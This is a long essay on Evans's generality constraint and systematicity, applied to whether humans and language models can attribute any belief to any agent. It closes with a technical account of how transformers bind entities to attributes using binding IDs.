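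Evans states the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), his posthumous book on how we think and talk about particular things. If a person can think that *a* is *F*, she must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which she has a conception. This holds the object fixed and varies the property. *Varieties of the generality constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) points out that Evans also intends the reverse, where the property is fixed and the object varies. He describes the thought that *a* is *F* as the place where two series of thoughts cross: *a* is *F*, *b* is *F*, *c* is *F* and so on, and *a* is *F*, *a* is *G*, *a* is *H* and so on.

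If $T(Fa)$ means that the thinker can think that *a* is *F*, the constraint is

$$T(Fa) \Rightarrow T(Ga) \text{ for every } G, \qquad T(Fa) \Rightarrow T(Fb) \text{ for every } b,$$

where *G* and *b* range over the properties and objects she can conceive of. Strictly speaking, the letters have to stand for her concepts and not for the things themselves, since she may have two ways of thinking about Ben without realizing that they concern the same man.

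Now let *a* be Anna, *b* be Ben, *F* be thinking that the cup is blue and *G* be thinking that the key is lost. Someone who can think $Fa$ and $Gb$ can conceive of both people and both properties, so she must also be able to think $Fb$ (Ben thinks that the cup is blue) and $Ga$ (Anna thinks that the key is lost). With 20 agents and 50 contents, fifty attributions are enough to mention each agent and each content at least once, and anyone who can make those fifty must be able to make all 1,000 possible attributions.

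Systematicity, read narrowly, doesn't extend to thoughts about new objects. Clapp and Duhau take Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition to cover only rearrangements of the same words, so that "John loves the girl" is tied to "the girl loves John" but not to "Sam loves the girl". On this definition, "Sally smokes" has no rearrangements, and "Anna thinks the cup is blue" can't be rearranged into a sentence about Ben. Fodor probably wouldn't have objected to including new objects, since he wrote elsewhere that whether a mind can think that Peter loves Mary depends on whether it can think about Peter. But Evans's constraint includes them explicitly.

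### Why structured thoughts have to recombine

Evans starts by observing that thoughts overlap. Thinking that John is happy is partly like thinking that he is sad, and partly like thinking that Harry is happy. Evans explains this overlap in terms of abilities, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn would explain it by an inner symbol for John that occurs in the first two thoughts. Thinking that John is happy exercises an ability to think of John and an ability to think of something as happy, and we exercise the first ability again when we think that he is sad. If someone could think of John only when thinking that he was happy, we would have no reason to say that she had two abilities rather than one.

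The generality constraint is part of what it is for a thought to be structured, so Evans doesn't have to explain why structured thoughts recombine, just as nobody has to explain why bachelors are unmarried. Fodor and Pylyshyn do have to explain it, because they are reporting a fact about the minds we find. An animal that could learn to pick the picture with the larger square but never the one with the larger triangle would be a counterexample to their claim. Evans would keep his constraint and conclude that the animal's response to the first picture wasn't a structured thought about a square and a triangle.

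Satisfying the constraint doesn't guarantee structure, though. A lookup table could have an entry for every pairing of agent and belief without using any one ability for both Anna and Ben. Evans's account also doesn't require separable inner symbols. In Smolensky's grid of numbers, no number is used only for Anna, but the network may still use the same operation whenever it retrieves one of her beliefs.

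Defining structured thought doesn't show that our own thoughts are structured. In *The Structure of Thoughts*, Lievers observes that our structured sentences might correspond to unstructured thoughts, and examines how Evans tries to rule this out. Evans argues that to think about an object, we need to know what distinguishes it from everything else. For each kind of object, there is a general answer to what makes two of them distinct. For cups, it is presumably that they are in different places at the same time. Knowing what it would be for this cup to be blue then comes from knowing which object is in question and knowing what it takes for an object to be blue. We can use either piece of knowledge without the other.

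The philosopher Christopher Peacocke thought that this argument relied on a questionable theory of identity. It does seem possible to think that something is moving in the fog without knowing whether it is a dog or a bush, and so without knowing what distinguishes things of its kind. In 1992 Peacocke offered a replacement, which assumed that having a concept is knowing what it takes for something to be what the concept refers to. Suppose a thinker can think $Fa$ and has the concept *b*. She knows what it takes for something to be *b* and what it takes for something to be *F*, and she understands how the parts of $Fa$ fit together. Peacocke concludes that she knows enough to know what it would be for $Fb$ to be true. The argument applies to numbers and moments in time as well as cups.

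Lievers complains that Peacocke's argument is too abstract, because it treats the link between our basic thoughts and perception as an afterthought. A more important problem here is that having the concept *b* involves being able to think *some* thoughts about *b*, but these might not include any that use *F*. A mind might store everything it needs for $Fb$ in two places and have no way to combine it. Peacocke could reply that such a mind doesn't have the concept *F*, only a narrower one that applies to certain objects. But this reply is hard to defend without assuming the generality constraint, which the argument was supposed to establish.

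### Filling in the blanks

Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans's generality constraint is a template. Anyone who uses it must specify what it means to be able to think something, what it means to entertain a thought, and which and how many other thoughts the thinker must be able to entertain.

Evans speaks of having the conceptual resources for a thought, which sounds weaker than being able to think it now. Clapp and Duhau suggest treating an ability as a disposition, so that someone can think that Ben is hungry if she would think it under certain conditions. How much the constraint demands then depends on which conditions are allowed. A person who loses track of a long sentence might understand it with a better memory, so Fodor and Pylyshyn would count her as competent. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp requires more, that a creature be able to think the thought independently of any particular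 stimulus. An animal that could represent food as nearby only while smelling it would not meet Camp's condition.

Evans holds that entertaining a thought requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true, but not believing it. A weaker standard might require only recognizing that a sentence is grammatical, or that it is the kind of thing that can be true. The choice of standard also determines whether the constraint concerns language or thought. Evans introduces the idea by discussing how we understand sentences, but he doesn't think that entertaining a thought depends on having a language, and few people would use a test of grammar to decide what a bee can think.

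The final blank can be filled with anything from "every other combination" to "a single other combination". Clapp and Duhau point out that a weak choice in one blank can balance a strong choice in another. The constraint may be trivial if all three choices are weak, and it is doubtful that even people satisfy it if all three are strong.

Even with its details filled in, the generality constraint could be either a necessary truth about structured thought or an empirical generalization about the minds we know of. The difference matters if a language model can attribute the belief about the cup to Anna but not to Ben. If the constraint is an empirical generalization, the model differs from the animals we know, but it may still have attributed a belief to Anna. If the constraint is a necessary truth, the failure with Ben is also evidence against the attribution to Anna.

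### An argument that changes readings halfway

Fodor argued that thought is probably compositional because thought is systematic and compositionality best explains why. He meant that what a thought represents as being the case depends on what its parts represent and how they fit together. Clapp and Duhau object that his two premises need different readings of what it is to grasp a thought.

Systematicity supports this conclusion only if grasping a thought involves knowing what would make it true. Otherwise systematicity doesn't show how the truth of a thought depends on its parts. But then it is no longer obvious that our thought is systematic. We know roughly what it would be for Obama to have passed the health care bill, but Clapp and Duhau think that out of context we have no idea what it would be for the health care bill to have passed Obama, although we can tell that the sentence is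 grammatical. If grasping a thought required only this grammatical competence, the first premise would be plausible, but it wouldn't support the conclusion.

Clapp and Duhau's example isn't decisive. Fodor and Pylyshyn only claimed that parts recombine when they keep roughly the same meaning, and "passed" changes its meaning if we imagine a clerk wheeling the printed bill past Obama. If "passed" still means "enacted", the sentence treats a bill as a legislator, and Fodor might say that such combinations don't count. Clapp and Duhau reply that he would need a way to identify them without relying on which thoughts turn out to be systematic.

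The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. The model may satisfy the constraint if entertaining a thought only means producing a grammatical sentence, but fail it if entertaining a thought means representing what someone believes.

Clapp and Duhau also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of making the systematicity of thought trivial, but this rests on an uncharitable reading. They take Fodor and Pylyshyn to say that language is systematic if anyone who can recognize one sentence as grammatical can also recognize its grammatical rearrangements. Applied to thought, this means that a thinker recognizes the grammatical sentences of her own inner language. A creature whose inner language was a phrase book, with no parts to rearrange, would do so automatically. That would be a serious problem if Fodor and Pylyshyn relied only on recognizing grammatical sentences, but they also appeal to *understanding*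 sentences. They argue that anyone who understands both sentences about John and the girl can think both thoughts. It isn't trivial that a creature that can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

### Is Caesar a prime number?

In a footnote, Evans limits the constraint to combinations in which the predicate is categorically appropriate to the subject. Someone who can think that two is prime and that Caesar crossed the Rubicon therefore needn't be able to think that Caesar is prime. Philosophers call such combinations category mistakes, and many think they are meaningless, not just false.

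The oddness is real, and it differs from ordinary falsehood. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* notes that "The number two isn't blue" sounds as odd as "The number two is blue." If the original claim were simply false, its negation should be simply true. The oddness can also depend on what people take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" sounds odd to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know that some are women.

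Camp argued in 2004 that we should drop Evans's proviso. She thinks competent thinkers can, and ought to be able to, grasp the thought that Caesar is a prime number. We can reason with it. If Caesar is a prime number, then Caesar is a number, and at least one number crossed the Rubicon. Camp also points out that people use such inferences to interpret metaphors. When Macbeth calls life a walking shadow, we understand him partly by considering what follows from being a shadow, such as being insubstantial and soon gone. She sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with a role in inference has truth conditions.

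A defender of Evans can reply that it is possible to draw inferences from a sentence without knowing what it would be for it to be true. A program could infer "Caesar is a number" from "Caesar is prime" by applying a rule to the words. This is a fair point about inference, but it gives the proviso little support, because a program could do the same with "two is prime". We also seem to know why Caesar isn't prime (he was a man, not a number), and it is hard to see how we could know this without understanding the claim we were rejecting. "Caesar isn't prime" may sound odd only because nobody would have a reason to say it.

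Belief attribution also has category-crossing cases. A cup isn't the kind of thing that has beliefs, so Evans's proviso would presumably excuse a thinker who couldn't represent the cup as thinking that Ben is lost. Yet children follow stories in which teapots have opinions, which gives Camp some support. Either way, the proviso doesn't excuse failures involving Anna and Ben, because both are people, and people can believe things about cups and keys.

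### How much recombination is enough?

Even setting aside the Caesar example, the strongest reading is hard for human beings to satisfy. Charles Travis argued in 1994 that if entertaining a thought requires grasping its truth conditions, normal people fail to entertain many of the thoughts that the constraint requires of them. As Clapp and Duhau note, Evans conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

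Imogen Dickie defended a weaker version in 2010. She starts from the claim that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to combine *a* with some reasonable range of other properties, and *F* with some reasonable range of other objects. She objects to two arguments for a strong version of this claim and offers a new argument for a weak one. People can more easily manage a reasonable range of combinations than every combination, but we then need to know which ranges are reasonable.

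The question is especially important when the thinker is an animal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that concepts must recombine freely. *Invertebrate Minds* describes a view on which a creature needs concepts of this kind to have a mind. On this view, a creature with the concepts *F*, *G*, *a* and *b* must be able to think every combination of them.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that this is too strict. His 2009 chapter *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* distinguishes several versions of the constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. In his example, a bee can think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and can also think that the brood chamber is above it. But the bee might be unable to think that there is nectar 200 metres north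 of the brood chamber. It navigates by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside, and it may have no way to combine the two. Carruthers therefore rejects the strong constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to combine its concepts in every way, and accepts a weak one that requires only some combinations.

That may be right for bees, but it is too weak to settle whether a system can attribute any belief to any agent. Suppose a system has three agents and three contents, and can form only these pairings:

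| | The cup is blue | The key is lost | The umbrella is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | yes |
| Cara | yes | yes | no |

The system can attribute two beliefs to each agent and each belief to two agents, so it can change either the agent or the belief in any attribution. This satisfies a constraint that requires only some recombination, but the system still can't attribute the belief about the cup to Ben or the belief about the key to Anna.

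Other philosophers deny that the bee has concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that Carruthers hasn't shown that honeybees satisfy the constraint, or that they meet the conditions for having one particular concept rather than another. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) extends the objection to theories, including Carruthers's own, on which the human mind consists largely of specialized subsystems. It argues that such minds can't recombine concepts freely, and so can't have conceptual thought.

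Clapp and Duhau make the opposite objection, that the bee may not violate even the strong constraint. If the bee uses separate systems of representation inside and outside the hive, each with its own grammar, then the mixed thought about nectar and the brood chamber is ungrammatical in both. They make a similar reply to Richard Kimberly Heck, who argued in 2007 that beliefs satisfy the constraint and visual perceptions don't. Heck supposed that vision might represent two points as the same colour only if they lie on one small, connected surface. Clapp and Duhau think this would show that vision has a different grammar from thought, rather than that vision breaks a rule it shares with thought.

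This defence could excuse almost any failure to combine two parts, since we could say that the parts belong to different systems of representation. We therefore need evidence for the boundary between the systems besides the failure itself. The bee's different methods of navigation provide some. If a language model could represent Anna but not Ben as thinking that the cup is blue, we would need similar evidence that it represents the two people in different ways before using this defence.

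## What would it take to attribute any belief to any agent?

So far, "thinks that the cup is blue" has counted as a single property that Anna or Ben might have. But it has parts of its own, and a system could be flexible about some of them and rigid about others. We can write an attribution as

$$B(a, p),$$

which reads "agent $a$ believes that $p$", and then change one thing at a time to see what systematicity and the generality constraint require.

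Evans's constraint covers every agent the thinker can conceive of, including herself, strangers ("whoever left this umbrella thinks it's in the car"), and presumably the dog who thinks the cat is up the oak tree. Whether it covers cups depends on Evans's proviso about categories.

The content of the belief is a harder case. Suppose a woman can think that the umbrella is wet, and can think of Ben as having various beliefs, but has never thought of anyone as believing that the umbrella is wet. If each of her "thinks that" phrases is an unbreakable unit, the constraint only requires her to recombine the units she has, and she has none for this belief. If she instead understands believing as a relation between someone and a thing that could be true, the constraint requires that she be able to think of Ben as believing that the umbrella is wet, because that is a thing that could be true. *Evans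 and First Person Authority* (Fricke, 2009) quotes a principle of Peacocke's that supports this relational view. Peacocke holds that the concepts in a plain thought are the same ones we use to specify what someone believes. If he is right, $p$ can be anything the thinker can entertain, including something false or so improbable that nobody has ever believed it, such as that the cup is spying on Ben for the teapot.

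The content also has to capture how the agent thinks of things. Suppose Ben is the man in the grey hat, but Anna doesn't know this. She may think that the man in the grey hat is late without thinking that Ben is late. A system that stored only "Anna, that man, late" could not distinguish these two beliefs.

Even on its narrow reading, systematicity implies that anyone who can attribute two beliefs to two agents in a single thought can also attribute them the other way round. Rearranging "Anna thinks the cup is blue" can't produce a thought about Ben. But "Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks the key is lost" contains both agents and both beliefs, so it can be rearranged into "Anna thinks the key is lost and Ben thinks the cup is blue."

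Agents can also appear in the content of a belief. "Anna thinks Ben is lying" and "Ben thinks Anna is lying" have the same parts in different roles, much like the sentences about John and the girl, so both demands require that a system able to represent one can also represent the other. This is worth testing separately because a system could represent Anna as a thinker and Anna as a topic in unrelated ways. Such a system might correctly attribute every belief about cups and keys to every agent, yet fail to represent what Ben thinks about Anna.

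Neither demand requires a thinker to understand more than one attitude. Someone might understand believing but not doubting. If she does understand doubting, Evans's constraint requires her to be able to combine it with the same agents and contents as believing.

How many levels of nested belief a thinker must be able to attribute depends on what counts as a content. If $p$ can be anything she can entertain, and she can entertain the thought that Ben thinks the cup is blue, then she can also think that Anna thinks that Ben thinks the cup is blue. This step can be repeated without end. Nobody can follow fifty levels, so this can only be a claim about her conceptual resources. Another thinker might attribute beliefs about cups, keys and the weather but never beliefs about beliefs. She would have fewer contents than we do, but she could still combine each of them with every agent.

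| What varies | Example of a change | Systematicity (narrow reading) | Generality constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | from Anna to a stranger | not required | required |
| Content | from the cup's being blue to the umbrella's being wet | not required | required, if believing is a relation to contents |
| Pairing | Anna and Ben swap beliefs | required, if one thought can contain both attributions | required |
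| Roles | from "Anna thinks Ben is lying" to "Ben thinks Anna is lying" | required | required |
| Attitude | from believing to doubting | optional | required only for attitudes the thinker understands |
| Depth | from Ben's belief to Anna's belief about it | optional | required only if contents include other attributions |

### Believing things oneself

Attributing a belief to yourself is an unusual case, because you can often do it without gathering any evidence about yourself. Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as if they had asked whether there *will* be one. *The Puzzle of Transparency* calls this Evans's "transparency" observation. To answer whether you believe that $p$, you use whatever procedure you have for answering whether $p$, then put "I believe that" in front of the result.

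Fricke argues that this is why we are so rarely wrong about our own beliefs. The procedure only requires us to hold on to a thought while adding something to it, which we also do when we infer "$p$ and $q$" from "$p$" and "$q$". In principle, $p$ could turn into some other thought along the way, but this hardly ever happens.

A computer program could follow the procedure too, by putting "I believe that" in front of any sentence it was about to assert. But Evans says that mastery of the procedure "cannot constitute full understanding" of the judgement, and that someone who knew nothing else about believing would have a "purely formal" grasp of it. To understand it fully, as Fricke explains, she must also know that other people can believe things, and that attributing beliefs to them takes a kind of evidence that also bears on her own case. And she must know that "I believe that $p$" can be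 true when $p$ is false.

In this passage, Evans says that someone who understands her own reports of belief must understand believing as something others can do. We need to add the generality constraint to conclude that she must also be able to attribute each of her beliefs to each person she knows.

A system that has only the procedure could never attribute a belief that it took to be false. It could put "Ben thinks that" in front of its own opinions as easily as "I believe that", and it could do the same for any other agent. The attribution would be right whenever the agent shared the system's opinion.

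The demand that we understand believing as something others can do goes back to P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959). Strawson's own summary of the argument, quoted in Latta's *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, is that we can ascribe states of consciousness to ourselves only if we can ascribe them to others, which requires picking the others out. We couldn't do that if all we had to go on was that they have states of consciousness. Strawson was attacking Descartes's picture of the mind, but he starts from the general claim that a predicate comes with a range of individuals of which we could meaningfully affirm it, whether or not it is true of them.

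Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, finds some of Strawson's main arguments dubious. José Luis Bermúdez objects more specifically that a predicate can be reusable without applying to other people. A solitary thinker could say of herself on Monday that she believes it is raining, and say it again on Thursday. She could also truly think that a stone does not believe it is raining. She can reuse the predicate in both these ways without ever having heard of another mind. *The Symmetry Thesis* (2008) concludes that the generality constraint alone can't establish what Strawson and Evans want it to. It gives a different argument for a weaker claim, roughly that a thinker who applies psychological predicates to herself must be able to apply at least some of them to others.

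Bermúdez seems to be right about the solitary thinker. But his objection doesn't apply to a thinker who already attributes beliefs to Ben. She can conceive of Ben as someone who believes things, so the constraint requires her to be able to attribute to him any other belief that she can attribute to someone. A language model that answers questions about Anna and Ben is in the same position.

### How an average can hide a gap

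Suppose we test a system on stories about Anna and Ben. Each story mentions both the blue cup and the lost key, and each agent forms each belief equally often. The table shows how often three imaginary systems name the right belief.

| | Anna, cup | Ben, key | Anna, key | Ben, cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| System 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
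| System 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The averages are identical, but the systems have different problems. System 1 is mediocre at everything. System 2 has trouble with Ben, whatever he believes. System 3 copes well with Ben and well with the cup, and fails only when they come together. A statistic called the interaction picks out this pattern:

$$I = \text{acc}(\text{Anna, key}) - \text{acc}(\text{Anna, cup}) - \text{acc}(\text{Ben, key}) + \text{acc}(\text{Ben, cup}),$$

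where acc is the accuracy on a pairing. For System 3,

$$I = 0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.3 = -0.6.$$

For the other two systems, $I = 0$. If changing the belief makes no difference with Anna, and changing the agent makes no difference with the key, we would expect an accuracy of 0.9 for Ben and the cup as well. System 3 falls short of this by 0.6. If its training had included only Anna with the cup and Ben with the key, $I$ would also equal its total accuracy on the two new pairings minus its total accuracy on the two familiar ones.

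A score of 0.3 is below the 0.5 we would expect from guessing between the two beliefs. System 3 may often attribute the belief about the key to Ben because it associates that belief with him.

The interaction alone doesn't show which pairing is the problem. It would also be −0.6 if Anna and the key were the bad pairing, so we have to look at the four scores as well. It is also zero for a system that fails equally on everything, and it can be negative when nothing is wrong with any particular pairing. This can happen if changing the agent to Ben and changing the belief to the cup each make the task somewhat harder, and each change divides the odds of a right answer by the same factor whether or not the other is made. If the accuracy is 0.98 with neither change and 0.90 with either one alone, it will be about 0.62 with both, which makes the interaction about −0.20. System 3 is different, because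 neither change does any harm by itself.

Chance matters less here if the test is big enough. With 100 independent stories for each pairing, the standard error of System 3's interaction is about 0.07, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a value of −0.6. With 10 stories for each pairing, the standard error is about 0.22, and we would want to repeat the test.

Averages become even less informative as the table grows. With 20 agents and 50 contents, a system could score 0.3 on one pairing and 0.9 on the other 999 and still average 0.8994, so the gap would be visible only in the scores for individual pairings.

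### When is a pairing new?

To test whether a system can attribute to Ben the belief that the cup is blue, researchers have to leave that pairing out of the training data while keeping both of its parts. Ben should appear with other beliefs, and other people should believe that the cup is blue. If Ben had never appeared as someone who believes things, a failure might only show that the system was unfamiliar with him in that role. Researchers also have to leave out paraphrases, since "Ben is convinced that the mug is blue" would give the system much the same information. Repeating the test with a different pairing left out each time also helps, because a system might succeed with Ben and the cup for reasons that don't apply to Anna and the key.

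Researchers can do all this when they train a small network on sentences they wrote themselves. With a large language model, they usually don't know what was in the training data. A few models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, come with their training text, but searching it for "Ben thinks the cup is blue" won't find every paraphrase.

If the story is newly written, the model can't have memorized what Ben thinks about the cup. But the name "Ben" may have appeared near the words "the cup is blue" many times in its training data, and that association could make either the right answer or a wrong one more likely.

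One remedy is to choose the parts at random from a large set. With 1,000 names, 1,000 objects and 20 colours, there are 20 million attributions of the form "Ben thinks the cup is blue". If we nest one person's belief inside another's, there are nearly 20 billion. A random one of these probably never appeared word for word in training, though nobody can guarantee it. Invented words would be safer, but they make failures harder to interpret. If a model gives the wrong answer when asked who thinks the dax is blue, the unfamiliar word may be the only cause.

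It may be more useful to compare pairings that were probably common in training with ones that were probably rare. If accuracy is the same for both, memory of particular pairings is a poor explanation of the model's success, even if we can't be sure that any of the pairings was new.

### Do people meet the demand?

Adults seem able to attribute any belief to any agent. Someone who hears that a stranger on the train thinks the moon is hollow can represent the stranger as thinking so, and can then represent her dentist as thinking the same. Psychologists have had little reason to test this. Their disputes concern how people track beliefs quickly and without stopping to think, and how infants track them at all.

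In 2009 the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed that humans have two systems for tracking beliefs. One is fast and makes few demands on memory but is inflexible. Infants have it, and adults keep using it. The other is slower and much more flexible, and develops later with the help of language. In 2013 they described what the fast system might represent instead of beliefs, and called the result a minimal theory of mind.

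The fast system relies mainly on *registration*. An agent registers an object at the location where she last encountered it, and she will act as though it is still there. Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the blue cupboard, so the fast system can predict that he will look there without representing him as believing anything.

In its simplest form, registration relates an agent, an object and a place. With three agents, four objects and five places, there are 60 possible registrations, and nothing in the account prevents the fast system from forming any of them. So the system could recombine its parts in all of these ways, but it can represent very few kinds of content. It can't represent Ben as thinking that all the cups are blue, or that it will rain tomorrow. It also can't represent mistakes about identity, because whether an agent registers an object doesn't depend on how she thinks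 of it. For example, it can't represent Anna as not knowing that Ben is the man in the grey hat.

Apperly and Butterfill treat this blind spot as a way to test the theory. Jason Low and Joseph Watts looked for it in 2013, using a figure that was red on one side and blue on the other. An onlooker who saw only one side at a time might think there were two figures. Adults could generally say what the onlooker would do, but their eye movements didn't anticipate it. Their eye movements did anticipate the action in a story where the false belief was about location. We would expect this if a fast system controls where people look first and can't handle identity.

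Peter Carruthers has objected that one system could explain these results. On his view, people can attribute beliefs from infancy, but do worse on tasks that demand more memory and attention. Working out what the onlooker saw requires rotating the figure mentally, which is hard to do quickly. In 2015 Rose Scott and colleagues also reported that 17-month-olds seem to understand attempts to deceive someone about identity. The infants apparently expected a thief to replace a stolen toy with one that looked the same, so that its owner wouldn't notice.

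The evidence from eye movements is uncertain in any case. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate four influential tasks that use anticipatory looking to test for false-belief understanding. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped doing so when they removed confounds. This is a problem for Apperly and Butterfill, who rely on such tasks, and for anyone who cites the tasks to show that infants attribute beliefs.

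Even if Apperly and Butterfill are right, adults can meet the demand, since Evans's constraint applies to thinkers and adults have the flexible system too. But Apperly and Butterfill's proposal shows that a system can lack most kinds of content without having trouble pairing any particular agent with the contents it has. If a model can attribute beliefs about locations to everyone and beliefs about identity to no one, it may have something like a minimal theory of mind. If it fails only on the pairing of Ben and the cup, that would need another explanation.

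People also run into limits on how deeply they can nest mental states. In 1998 Peter Kinderman and colleagues found that adults answering questions about stories made far more errors at the fifth level than at the fourth. But in 2015 Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues found that people could follow at least seven levels, and did so more easily when they watched actors play out the scene than when they heard it described. The earlier limit therefore looks more like a difficulty with long sentences than a missing concept.

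### A programming language for minds

Researchers have also tried to say exactly what a mind would need in order to attribute beliefs this freely. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* builds its case around a real programming language called memo. In one example, Ali chooses a bar after work, and Zoe wants to meet him there but doesn't know which bar he will choose. The program represents her view of the matter roughly like this:

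```
Zoe: thinks[ Ali: chooses(a bar, favouring good ones nearby) ]
```

The rule for "thinks" allows any agent's name before the colon and any list of statements in the brackets. Swapping the names makes Ali the one thinking about Zoe. Since the statements can contain "thinks", the same rule also covers what Ali thinks Zoe thinks, and so on to any depth.

Memo also keeps Ali's actual choice separate from Zoe's belief about it, so she can be wrong. It rules out some programs, but the same restrictions apply to every agent. For example, if Zoe is uncertain where Ali is, memo rejects a program in which she goes to whichever bar he is in, because she would have to know where he is.

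Memo contains no information about bars or walking distances. The programmer supplies it in ordinary code outside Memo. The paper offers this as an answer to Fodor's old puzzle about how a specialised part of the mind could reason about things outside its speciality. It also suggests how a mind could attribute beliefs about almost anything. The part that handles believing doesn't need to contain information about cups, as long as another part can supply it.

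The reduced version of memo that stands in for a three-year-old lacks "thinks" but keeps a simpler construct, "knows". In a classic task, a child learns that a candy box contains a pencil and must say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The full language can store the friend's belief separately from the fact. The reduced version can at best represent the friend as knowing what is in the box, which links her directly to the child's own information, so it predicts that she will say "a pencil". Three-year-olds typically make this mistake, and we would make it too if we just put "my friend thinks that" in front of our own opinion.

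This reduced language and Apperly and Butterfill's fast system are limited in different ways. The fast system can predict where Maxi will look, because he registered the chocolate in the blue cupboard, but the reduced language can't represent his mistake at all. If both are roughly right, there is more than one "simpler theory of mind", and we should be careful about saying that a model has the theory of mind of a young child.

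The proposal is still thin as evidence about people. It assumes, for the sake of the example, that three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they can't represent false beliefs, which Bloom and German would dispute. Memo's 24 published example programs use "knows" 87 times and "thinks" only 43 times, which the paper takes to fit the view that knowledge is a more basic concept than belief. But the difference could just as easily reflect the kinds of situation that programmers like to model. The paper doesn't claim that memo captures the adult theory of mind perfectly, and it leaves open which concepts belong in such a theory.

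The problem we met with Smolensky's network also arises here. Memo accepts any agent with any belief because its designers wrote the rule that way, but nobody designed a language model's rule for "thinks". The paper suggests that we can ask which cognitive representations a trained network implements. For a language model, that means finding out how it represents which belief is Anna's and which is Ben's while it reads a story about both.

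## How does a transformer keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

Before a model can keep Anna's belief apart from Ben's, it has to keep track of simpler pairings. If it reads "Anna loves the pie. Ben loves the jam." and someone asks what Ben loves, it has to track which food goes with which person. Researchers call this binding, and they usually call Anna and Ben the entities and the pie and the jam their attributes.

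A network that only added up its vectors for Anna, Ben, the pie and the jam couldn't tell who loved what, because the total would be the same if Anna loved the pie and Ben loved the jam or if Anna loved the jam and Ben loved the pie. Smolensky's tensor products solve this problem.

A transformer keeps a separate vector at each token position, so it doesn't lose information in quite this way. But it still needs to connect the jam with Ben. To answer the question, attention has to put more weight on the position of "jam" than on the position of "pie". If the vector at "jam" represented only jam, and the vector at "pie" only pie, a query about Ben would match them equally well.

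A transformer can write Ben's identity into the vector at "jam", because "Ben" comes earlier in the text. Alternatively, it can give Ben and the jam the same arbitrary label, as a cloakroom puts the same number on your ticket and your coat. The cloakroom doesn't need to record your name or what your coat looks like.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) first stated the cloakroom account for language models in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They propose that a model constructs an abstract tag, called a binding ID, for each pair of entity and attribute, and stores it with both. If we number the pairs from 0, Anna and the pie share tag 0, and Ben and the jam share tag 1.

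They write the vectors at the two kinds of position as

$$\Gamma_E(e, k) \quad \text{and} \quad \Gamma_A(a, k),$$

where $e$ is the entity, $a$ is the attribute and $k$ is the number of the tag. So the vector at "jam" depends on the jam and on the number 1, and the hypothesis is that nothing else at that position affects the answer. When someone asks about Ben, the model finds the tag stored with him and retrieves the attribute that has the same tag.

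If this is right, researchers should be able to replace one item without affecting the rest, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. In a second story, Cara loves the soup and Dev loves the toast. The soup has tag 0, like the pie. If we replace the vector at "pie" in the first story with the vector at "soup", the model should answer that Anna loves the soup, and its answer about Ben shouldn't change.

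Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Each story said that two people lived in the capitals of two different countries. They then asked the model which city one of the people lived in, so it also had to work out, for example, that the capital of France is Paris. The answers changed as predicted. When they replaced an entity and its attribute together, the model answered correctly about the new person and spread its probability roughly evenly when asked about the old one.

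This is good evidence that the model doesn't write the owner's identity into the attribute. In our example, the copied vector comes from a story in which the soup is Cara's. If the vector encoded "Cara's" instead of "tag 0", a query about Anna shouldn't match it.

The other prediction is position independence. The model is supposed to match tags, so the vectors' apparent positions in the text shouldn't matter. This is easy to test in LLaMA because it brings in a token's position during each attention lookup instead of storing it in the residual stream, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without altering the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two entities had almost no effect, while swapping those of the attributes had a small effect because the model gave a higher probability to whichever attribute seemed to come later.

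Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy. That seems fair, since the later food gets the boost no matter who owns it, so the boost can't be how the model tracks ownership. But the bias would still affect the model's uncorrected answers.

### Swapping the tags

So far the tag could be mixed up with the item in any way at all. Feng and Steinhardt make the more specific proposal that the model just adds them:

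$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the entity and the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are their tag vectors. The two tag vectors can differ, as long as the model matches them. Adding a tag vector to each representation doesn't bring back the original problem, because each sum stays at its own position.

If the model adds the tag, researchers can change it and leave the item alone. They only need the difference between the two tags,

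$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0),$$

which they can estimate by averaging the vectors at the second attribute over many stories and subtracting the average at the first. The particular countries roughly cancel out, and what remains is whatever distinguishes second attributes from first ones. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples for this.

Now we can trace the pie and the jam through a swap. The model starts with

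$$\text{pie: } f_A(\text{pie}) + b_A(0), \qquad \text{jam: } f_A(\text{jam}) + b_A(1).$$

We add $\Delta_A(1)$ to the vector at "pie" and subtract it from the vector at "jam", which gives

$$\text{pie: } f_A(\text{pie}) + b_A(1), \qquad \text{jam: } f_A(\text{jam}) + b_A(0).$$

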